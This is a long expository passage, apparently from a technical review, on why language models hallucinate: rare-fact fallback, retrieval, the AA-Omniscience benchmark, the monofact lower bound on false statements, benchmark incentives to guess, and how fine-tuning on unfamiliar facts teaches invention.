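Falling back on common answers can also make a model right by luck, so accuracy on rare facts can overstate what it knows. A model that guesses Vienna for a composer it knows nothing about will be right if the composer came from Vienna. Mallen and colleagues saw signs of this in PopQA. For relations with few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Accuracy on some relations, such as the country of a place, was high and depended little on popularity.

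Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, trace the problem to the training loss. In their example, a corpus states that Brand A shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it states that Brand B shoes are blue. A model that ignores the brand and always gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 has an average loss of only 0.008 on these sentences, compared with zero for a model that has learned both facts. If the two statements were equally common, a model that ignored the brand would have a loss of 0.69, almost 90 times as much. Learning the rare fact therefore reduces the loss, but only very slightly.

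Badhe and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of weight updates. A fact's expected contribution to the updates is proportional to its frequency, and later updates from common material can overwrite what little the model has learned about a rare fact. The next section covers a theoretical analysis in which facts that occur only once set a lower limit on the error rate.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the fallback with the question "What is Yungay the capital of?" They used beam search to list a model's top 50 answers. The correct answer, Yungay Province, came 29th, with a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³³. They take its presence on the list as a sign that the model has some memory of the fact.

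That reading is doubtful because the probability is lower than the chance of guessing six tokens in a row at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. The right answer also repeats a name from the question, so the model could have produced it by adding "Province" to "Yungay" without having memorized the fact. The example still shows that neither sampling nor a few extra attempts would recover the answer.

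The same doubt applies to their wider results. Qwen3-4B, a base model from Alibaba, gave the right answer first for 13% of PopQA questions and included it among 50 candidates for 32%. Some of the difference must come from facts the model has partly learned, but a list of 50 common answers to a question about a country or an occupation will often include the right one by chance.

### Training against the common wrong answers

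If popular answers crowd out the right ones, then making the popular answers less probable should help. Liu and colleagues tested this by continuing to train base models with two losses. The first is the ordinary loss on text that states the correct fact. The second comes from direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to the same question. With o₊ as the right answer and o₋ as a popular wrong one, its loss is

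loss = −log σ(β · [log π(o₊)/π₀(o₊) − log π(o₋)/π₀(o₋)])

Here π is the probability from the model being trained, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. The researchers found the popular wrong answers by running beam search on the questions and counting which responses the model gave most often for each type of question.

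The results for Qwen3-4B on PopQA were:

| Further training | Right answer first | Right answer among 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| Preference loss only | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Ordinary loss only | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| Both losses | 37.7% | 66.4% |

The preference loss hurt performance when used alone. It depends only on the difference between the two answers, so a model can reduce it by making the wrong answer less probable without learning the right one. Adding it to the ordinary loss raised the score by nearly eight points. This gain supports the fallback explanation, because the two better versions learned the same facts, but only one was also trained against the popular wrong answers.

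The table shows how well a model can learn a list of facts, but it is weak evidence about rare facts in general. The researchers trained the model three times on each of about 13,000 of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions, so most of the test questions must have been in the training data. The training also lowered accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 71.8% to 66.1%, although scores on one of two mathematics tests rose. Fine-tuning on little-known facts can also teach a model to make up answers, a separate problem that other experiments have studied.

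### Rare names in code

The fallback explanation also applies to code. Suppose a popular storage library has a function called "upload_file", and a little-used library calls its equivalent "push_object". A model that has rarely seen the second library may write "upload_file" for it too, because that name usually appears at that point in similar programs. Running the program would reveal this error at once, whereas a wrong birthplace can go unnoticed.

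An invented package name can do more damage. Programmers install packages from public collections by name, and anyone can publish code under an unused name. If a model repeatedly produces the same plausible invented name, an attacker can publish harmful code under it, and programmers who follow the model's suggestion may install that code.

Training frequency could matter less for code than for factual questions. Function names often follow conventions, so a model may guess a rare one correctly, and the surrounding program may already contain the name. Kandpal and colleagues list source code among the tasks their results might extend to, but they tested only factual questions.

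### Retrieval as a remedy for missing facts

Instead of teaching a model more facts, developers can use retrieval, in which a search system finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. Accuracy rose at every level of frequency, and rose most for rare facts. The search did slightly worse on rare facts, so retrieval reduced but did not remove the dependence on frequency.

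Mallen and colleagues gave their models a single paragraph. With a neural search system called Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without help. GPT-3 also improved overall, by seven points, but this average combines large gains and large losses:

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% | 10% |
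| Wrong without retrieval | 17% | 49% |

Adding a retrieved paragraph changed GPT-3's answer from wrong to right on 17% of the questions and from right to wrong on 10%. The effect depended mostly on whether the paragraph contained the answer, which it did for only 42% of questions. The published figures imply that paragraphs containing the answer raised accuracy from about 51% to 84%, while paragraphs without it lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%.

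The losses matter most for well-known subjects, where the model can often answer correctly without retrieval. For these subjects, retrieval either did not improve accuracy or reduced it. Mallen and colleagues therefore set a popularity threshold for each relation and used retrieval only for subjects below it. In the best version, GPT-3 generated its own background passage for popular subjects and used Contriever for the rest. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Skipping unnecessary searches can also halve the cost of using GPT-3.

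The threshold helped small models much less because they had memorized so few facts that retrieval was almost always the better choice. A system that relies on popularity must also identify the subject of each question correctly, which is easy in PopQA because the researchers generated every question from a database entry.

These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier and a single search. Current systems can search repeatedly and discard poor results, so they may lose less on familiar questions. They still need some stored knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve nothing useful. Retrieval also helps only if the model uses what it finds. In the earlier example of the Battle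 of White Mountain, a model replaced the date in its input with the one it knew.

### Where current models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures models' knowledge separately from their willingness to decline questions. Its first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without documents or search, with instructions to answer only if they are confident.

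Another language model grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. A response that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses in these four groups, the three main scores are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

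index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It doesn't give the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The table shows both for four models from November 2025, with the second and last columns of figures calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates:

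| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Incorrect share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the four models because it declined to answer so often. When it did give a definite answer, it was wrong at least as often as GPT-5, so users had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku than one from GPT-5.

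Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The questions are deliberately hard, and the developers used leading models to filter them, so these rates are much higher than a user would see on ordinary questions.

In Artificial Analysis's tests, no model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The company colours the scores from worst to best within each domain, so readers can use the colours to choose a model for legal questions, but not to tell whether models are less reliable on law than on health. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often each fact appears in training data, so frequency is only one possible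 reason for the differences.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a revised set of 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores are not comparable with those from the first version. Most models score lower on the new set, but the best result is now 54, compared with 4.8 on the original questions a year earlier.

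Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with that score, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 |
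| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon ranks higher on the index only because the index subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The two models differ far more in how often they decline to answer than in how many questions they answer correctly, so a model with low accuracy on rare facts does not necessarily invent answers often.

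Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current list, 4%. Since its index is no higher than Fable's 46, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. The lowest rate on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model of that size is unlikely to know many of the answers, so it probably achieved this rate by declining almost every question.

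## Why some invention follows from facts seen only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of training statements that occur exactly once. This gives a mathematical reason why a model that lacks a fact will often write something false instead of declining.

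### Estimating what the training data lacks

Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn this only from a text that mentions it. By contrast, it can learn from other examples that 572 is less than 120,523, even if that inequality never occurred in training. Kalai and Vempala call facts of this second kind systematic and see no statistical reason for models to get them wrong.

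A monofact is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the total number of statements, counting repeats. Suppose a sample of ten statements contains one fact three times, another twice and five others once each. Its monofact rate is 50%.

This rate estimates the missing mass, which is the share of new statements from the same source that would contain facts the sample lacks. The method, Good-Turing estimation, goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, the other nine will lack its fact only if that fact occurred once, so the chance is 50%. A new statement is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so about half of all new statements should also contain facts that the sample lacks. The method works for any distribution of facts, although the estimate is very rough for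 a sample of ten.

### The lower limit on false statements

For n training statements, the result of Kalai and Vempala holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

false statement rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here r is the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, and the last term allows for sampling error. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives the same probability have an average frequency equal to that probability in the source of the training data. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make this true.

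The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each text contains at most one fact.
- The training texts are independent draws from a fixed source that contains only true statements.
- There are far more possible false statements than true ones.
- The training data gives no clue about which unseen statements are true, so all of them are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency.

The first two assumptions describe an idealised training set, and errors in real data would probably add more false statements to the model's output. The fourth is the most doubtful, because many facts are partly predictable. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can correctly predict their lunch on a day missing from its training data.

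The proof has three main steps:

1. By Good-Turing estimation, the monofact rate is close to the probability that a new statement from the source is absent from the training data.
2. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about the same total probability as the source does. A miscalibrated model can fall short, but only by the amount of its miscalibration.
3. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't tell which ones are true. Nearly all of the probability from step 2 therefore goes to false statements.

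Suppose unseen facts account for 20% of the source, and there are 2,000 of them among 2 billion false statements. A calibrated model that can't tell the facts from the false statements spreads 20% of its probability over the whole set, so only about one in a million of its new statements is true.

The lower limit on false statements can't be much higher for calibrated models in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple model that picks a random unseen statement with a probability equal to the monofact rate and otherwise repeats a training fact. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements never exceeds the monofact rate.

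### Applying the limit to domains

If a training set of 10,000 statements includes 2,000 monofacts (20%) and miscalibration is 5 percentage points, the lower limit is about 15%. The table shows what happens if 9,500 of the statements come from a well-covered domain and 500 from a thin one, with 5 points of miscalibration in each. Its figures are based on the assumption that false statements are so numerous that the term 3r/δ is negligible.

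| | All statements | Well-covered domain | Thin domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Monofacts | 2,000 | 1,700 | 300 |
| Monofact rate | 20% | 18% | 60% |
| Limit before sampling error | 15% | 13% | 55% |
| Limit with 99% confidence | 9% | 7% | 27% |

Sampling error lowers the limit by 6 points for the full set and by 28 points for the thin domain. Even so, the thin domain's limit is about four times that of the well-covered domain.

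The figures for separate domains are an inference from the theorem. Kalai and Vempala give a version for several types of fact, but it counts false statements of each type as a share of everything the model writes. By that measure, the thin domain's 300 monofacts are only 3% of the total, which is less than the sampling term, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. To get a rate within the thin domain, one has to treat its 500 statements as a separate training set for which all the assumptions hold. The calibration assumption may not hold, because the domain supplies only 5% of the statements and a model could be badly miscalibrated within it but still look well calibrated overall.

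A domain with little text doesn't always have a high monofact rate. If the 500 statements repeated 50 facts ten times each, the rate would be zero. A large domain can also have a high rate. Kalai and Vempala mention notes of public meetings, which often record details that appear nowhere else. Developers remove duplicate texts from their corpora, which can turn a repeated fact into a monofact.

The theorem doesn't explain invented citations either. Most publications appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so Kalai and Vempala expect few of them to be monofacts. They suggest that models may invent references because they lack the capacity to store so many.

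### From writing statements to judging them

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a similar limit in a way that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They compared writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half of the test items are valid statements from the training source, and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if its probability for that statement is above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They proved that

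error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate in judging − V/E − d

V is the number of valid statements, and d measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the source gives them.

The factor of two comes from adding the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- Suppose the judge accepts 3% of all possible errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/E, so it writes one of them at least 3% of the time.
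- Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up 20% of the source. If d is small, the model gives about 20% of its probability to rejected statements. The valid ones can hold very little of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/E and there are few of them. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to errors.

The model writes errors at least about 23% of the time. The misclassification rate is half that, 11.5%, because each kind of item makes up half of the test.

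With arbitrary facts, the judge can't recognise a true statement that was missing from training. If such statements make up 20% of the source, the misclassification rate is about 10% and the error rate about 20%, much as in the earlier theorem. The new result also applies to errors unrelated to rare facts. For example, a model that chooses each word from only the previous two has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time if both are equally common.

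The theorem with prompts has one advantage over the earlier limit when questions have relatively few wrong answers. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers for each right one. At 99% confidence, the term 3r/δ would subtract 82 percentage points from the earlier limit, leaving almost nothing, while the corresponding term in the theorem with prompts subtracts about half a point. But that theorem's sampling term subtracts 90 points with 10,000 training examples and 4 points with 10 million, so it guarantees little unless the training set is very large.

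Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should produce calibrated models. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would reduce the training loss, so an optimiser should find that improvement. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account. However, those tests measured confidence in answers A to D, not calibration over everything a model might write.

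### Why tests reward guessing

Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still rank below an answer that contains false statements.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and can guess 6 of the other 30 correctly. It scores 70 if it declines the uncertain questions and 76 if it guesses, although guessing adds 24 wrong answers. When wrong answers and declined questions both score zero, declining never gives a higher expected score than the best guess.

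As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with confidence c in its answer then has an expected score of c − 3(1 − c), which is positive only if c is above 75%. In the example, guessing would now gain 6 points for correct answers and lose 72 for wrong ones. The AA-Omniscience index described earlier subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

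*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case about tests that measure only accuracy. The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much benchmark scores influence training. The low hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon suggest that developers can train models to decline to answer even while such tests remain common.

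### Experiments that vary the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory with training sets whose monofact rate they controlled. They started with real film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could produce samples that contained almost no monofacts or consisted almost entirely of them.

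Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. After "drama", for instance, such a model picks a year that followed "drama" in any training record, so it can easily produce a false combination. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is only half as fast, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration rose too. The relationship varied between models and datasets, and Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide rather than a formula for predicting error rates.

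They also fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two sizes of GPT-2 on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a name and six other details, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. The details were randomly generated, so the base models couldn't have learned the biographies in pretraining, and the experiment therefore tests fine-tuning coverage. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts wrote fewer false biographies and learned the facts faster.

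The number of different facts changed along with the monofact rate, which complicates this result. A sample of 10,000 biographies with a monofact rate of 99.8% contains almost 10,000 different biographies. At 15.5%, the lowest rate tested, it contains at most about 5,800, because every biography that isn't a monofact occurs at least twice. The models had less to memorise when the monofact rate was low, and this alone could have reduced errors.

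Miao and Kearns then tried deliberately miscalibrating a model. They trained T5-small normally for two thirds of the training period, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. The share of false biographies fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about people in the data stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

Which timing worked depended on the type of model. Late repetition also helped T5-large, but it increased false statements from both GPT-2 models. For GPT-2, repeating examples early in training reduced false statements by 8–10%. Repeating examples both early and late had little or no effect on any of the models.

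The 40% reduction may help users less than it appears to. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model very confident about a few facts, so it generates those more often and makes fewer uncertain statements. This improves the score when the model can write about anyone, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a particular person whose biography occurred only once. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they aren't wanted.

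### When unseen statements are useful

Some statements that are missing from the training data are discoveries. The original theory allows for almost none of these, because it assumes that a model can't tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adds a group of unseen statements that the data makes plausible without settling whether they are true. If the statements a model picks from this group are true with probability q, it makes q/(1 − q) discoveries for every false statement. That is one discovery for every false statement at q = 0.5, and one for every nine at q = 0.1.

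The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B. In one task, the models received a set of chemical elements, the desired properties of a material and a partial description of its crystal structure, and had to propose its formula. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in its September 2025 version. The researchers counted a combination of elements as a monofact if it occurred only once in the training data, so each "fact" covers a group of possible materials. Hydrogen and oxygen, for example, form both water and hydrogen peroxide.

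More monofacts led to more discoveries in both models, and in a second task about DNA sequences. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the new materials when its training data had no monofacts and 27.8% when it had only monofacts. Discoveries still increased when the researchers kept the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety can't be the only explanation for the increase. It could still be the only explanation for the result of the biography experiment, which measured false statements.

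More monofacts didn't always lead to more false proposals. When the test materials came from the same 2024 database as the training data, both discoveries and false proposals increased with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. For newer test materials, 98–99% of proposals were already absent from the training data at every monofact rate, so more monofacts couldn't add many unseen proposals, and a larger share of the proposals were correct. Good-Turing estimation assumes that new items come from the same source as the sample, so the monofact rate doesn't necessarily predict errors on inputs from a different domain.

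Uzunoglu and colleagues also labeled a proposal false unless it exactly matched the formula in the database, so some "false" proposals may have been real materials with the right properties.

The benefit of monofacts disappeared when gpt-oss-20b trained on its second-stage data three or five times instead of once. Calibration error then rose with the monofact rate, which fits the theory's prediction that miscalibration weakens the link. A dataset's monofact rate is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour unless one knows how many times the model trained on that dataset.

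### Which models and errors the limit covers

Kalai and Vempala stress that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. It applies to calibrated models, which produce new statements at the same rate as their source. Kalai and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to a system that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replies "I don't know", because such a system is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

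Miscalibration alone doesn't prevent errors, which also depend on which statements the model assigns probability to. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied how often a model, calibrated or not, produces statements absent from its training data ("unseen" statements). Under nearly the same assumptions, they proved that almost all such statements are false. If a model produces unseen statements 8% of the time and at most one unseen statement in a million is true, its rate of false statements is at least 7.999%, with 99% confidence. Within this framework, a model can avoid false statements entirely only by never producing unseen ones.

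They reran the film experiment and found that every new record their models produced was false. In a second test, they trained similar models on 2,350 short customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether each new text could be a review. The share of new texts closely tracked the share the judges rejected. Nobody checked whether the texts were true, so this shows only that unfamiliar word sequences from simple models often don't look like reviews.

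Das and Srivastava also dropped the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without it, the error term in the earlier limit grows with the size of the training set until the limit falls below zero. Their replacement avoids this problem, but it divides the missing mass by the number of possible facts plus one. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, it guarantees only about one false statement in five million. Under these weaker assumptions, the theory still shows that some invention will occur, but it no longer guarantees a rate high enough to matter in practice.

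*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of proof to argue that every language model must hallucinate. The proof lists all possible models and defines a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one input. This proves that no model is right about everything, but it doesn't show how often models fail or connect the failures to rare facts. It also counts every output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

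The monofact limit covers only facts that occur once, but models often get more frequent facts wrong too. As described earlier, BLOOM correctly answered only about a quarter of the questions that had ten relevant documents in its training data. A model's error rate can therefore be far higher than the monofact rate.

The limit also doesn't apply to errors about a text or record that the user supplies. In principle, a system can compare its output with that input and discard anything the input doesn't support, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why such errors must occur. A wrong restaurant name in a description or an unrelated sentence in a translation needs a different explanation, even if the model never saw the name or topic in training.

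## How fine-tuning on unfamiliar material teaches a model to invent

Fine-tuning can teach a model to invent even when every example in the fine-tuning set is true. Suppose an example asks when a small county adopted its noise ordinance and gives the correct date. If the date appeared in the base model's pretraining data, the example makes an existing association easier to use. If it didn't, the model can reduce the loss only by memorising the date or by learning to write a plausible date for any similar question. Examples with facts the base model hasn't seen should be most common in domains with thin pretraining coverage, where the person or larger model writing the answers is most likely to have information the base model lacks.

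Summaries can pose the same problem when they contain details that the input doesn't, as with the truncated parliamentary transcripts described earlier. But most of the evidence comes from short questions that models answer from memory, because researchers can check what the base model had already learned.

In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) had two LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, answer questions from TriviaQA. They then built a fine-tuning set from each model's results, using the correct answer where the model had been right and "I don't know" where it had been wrong. They fine-tuned one copy of the smaller model on each set. After five passes through the data, the copy trained on the smaller model's results gave 426 wrong answers to about 17,500 new questions, and the copy trained on the larger model's results gave 1,134.

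The larger model's set contained fewer "I don't know" targets, so the small model trained on it attempted more questions and got more of them right (7,475 compared with 6,614). Wrong answers rose from 6% to 13% of the answers it gave, but the extra questions were probably harder. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model learned to guess or became more likely to answer in general.

### Sorting facts by how well the base model knows them

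Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, controlled the share of unknown facts directly. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata. They put each question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, then sorted the questions into four categories:

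| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

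The correct answer to the last question is Hubbard County. The base model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas, which fits the tendency described earlier to fall back on common answers. The "unknown" label seems accurate, since fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of unknown test questions correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered the same 12 relations as the fine-tuning sets but different facts, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. The models always gave an answer, so the researchers used the drop in accuracy as a measure of hallucination.

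### Slow learning and a near-linear loss

The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training made it memorise the unknown examples too, and accuracy fell. When the training set was half known and half unknown examples, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

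A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which alone could explain lower accuracy. To test this, the researchers deleted the unknown examples and trained on the rest. At the best stopping point, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the models trained without unknown facts were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the share of examples deleted. Unknown facts therefore reduced accuracy only once the model had memorised them.

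A linear regression summarised the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples that the model has fitted, and U is the share made up of unknown examples that it has fitted. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. It implies that memorising every unknown example in the set where half the examples are unknown lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points, which matches the observed drop.

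The damage also extended to seven relations absent from the fine-tuning data, although the coefficient for unknown examples was smaller in magnitude there, at −3.0. Training a model on the locations of obscure places can therefore make it worse at naming the founders of organisations.

A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts eventually got worse at recalling even facts it had known well. It answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

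Fine-tuning only on highly known facts gave a lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than fine-tuning on maybe-known facts (43.6%) or the natural mixture (43.5%). The difference came mainly from test facts that the base model recalled inconsistently. These results come from one model, and serious damage took far more passes over the training data than most fine-tuning uses.

### Imitating the answers to unfamiliar questions

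Accuracy alone doesn't show what a model writes when it lacks an answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that it imitates the targets of the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning set. If the model can't connect those questions to their answers, it can still reduce the loss by learning a single distribution Q of answers to use for all of them. The best choice minimises

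−∑ᵢ log Q(yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the targets of the unfamiliar examples. The solution is to give each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those targets. Suppose the answers are multiple-choice letters, and half of the unfamiliar targets are B and half are C. Giving B and C a probability of 0.5 each produces a loss of 0.69 per example, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over A to D.

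Kang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 2 7B on each of two sets of examples from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In the first set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and in the second they were all B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached an even split between B and C.

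They also fine-tuned models on three versions of TriviaQA:

- With the true answer as the target for every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it declined more often as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets assigned at random, it declined about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

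The model learns to decline selectively only if the "I don't know" targets are paired with questions it can't answer. The random version shows that the number of these targets doesn't explain the behavior.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own outputs, produced the same pattern. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Models guessed on unfamiliar questions when "I don't know" also lost 3 points, but declined to answer when it scored zero. This fits the earlier argument about penalties for wrong answers.

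Longer texts, such as biographies, are harder to relabel because they may mix familiar and unfamiliar details. Kang and colleagues instead used a reward model, a second model that scores the text. A reward model's scores can also be guesses when the subject is unfamiliar. One trained on text from GPT-3.5 scored text about such subjects far too high, probably because its training data included true statements it couldn't verify. When the researchers used training text from the same base model as the reward model, the unfamiliar examples were mostly false, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar material low scores.

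With ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in the biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text and to 64% with the more cautious reward model. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%, in the same order. The more cautious reward model did not reduce the number of true facts, so the model was not simply writing less of everything.

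If the same holds for other kinds of text, a fine-tuning set full of confident, specific records from a sparsely covered domain will teach a model to write such records about subjects absent from its training data. Using less specific target text in those examples should make the output vaguer.

### Fine-tuning on popular and obscure facts

A fact that was in the pretraining corpus can also cause trouble if the model learned it only weakly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, selected PopQA questions that each had one of three answers: the USA for a country, soccer for a sport or actor for an occupation. They made one fine-tuning set from questions about more popular subjects, such as Chrysler and the actor Vanessa Angel, and another from questions about little-known subjects with the same three answers.

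The test used only questions whose answers were not among the training answers, so repeating those could not help. The model fine-tuned on popular subjects scored 44.5%, and the one fine-tuned on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The base model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning, so even the obscure examples helped it learn the task.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference through attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token of the input contributes to the next prediction. In their simplified one-layer model, each possible answer gets a score of

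a · (score from the subject's name) + (1 − a) · (score from the type of question)

where a is the share of attention on the name. Suppose the name of a little-known composer gives Graz 2 points, while the words "place of birth" give Vienna 1 point, with no other contributions. Graz wins if 2a is greater than 1 − a, so a must be above 1/3. For a famous composer whose name gives the right city 8 points, a only has to be above 1/9. If fine-tuning lowers a from 0.5 to 0.25, the model gets the little-known composer wrong and the famous one right, although it still stores both facts.

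Training on an obscure fact can reduce the model's attention to the subject's name. This happens when the name supports the right answer less than the type of question does. Because all questions of that type share the same wording, the change affects answers about every subject. Training on well-known facts has the opposite effect.

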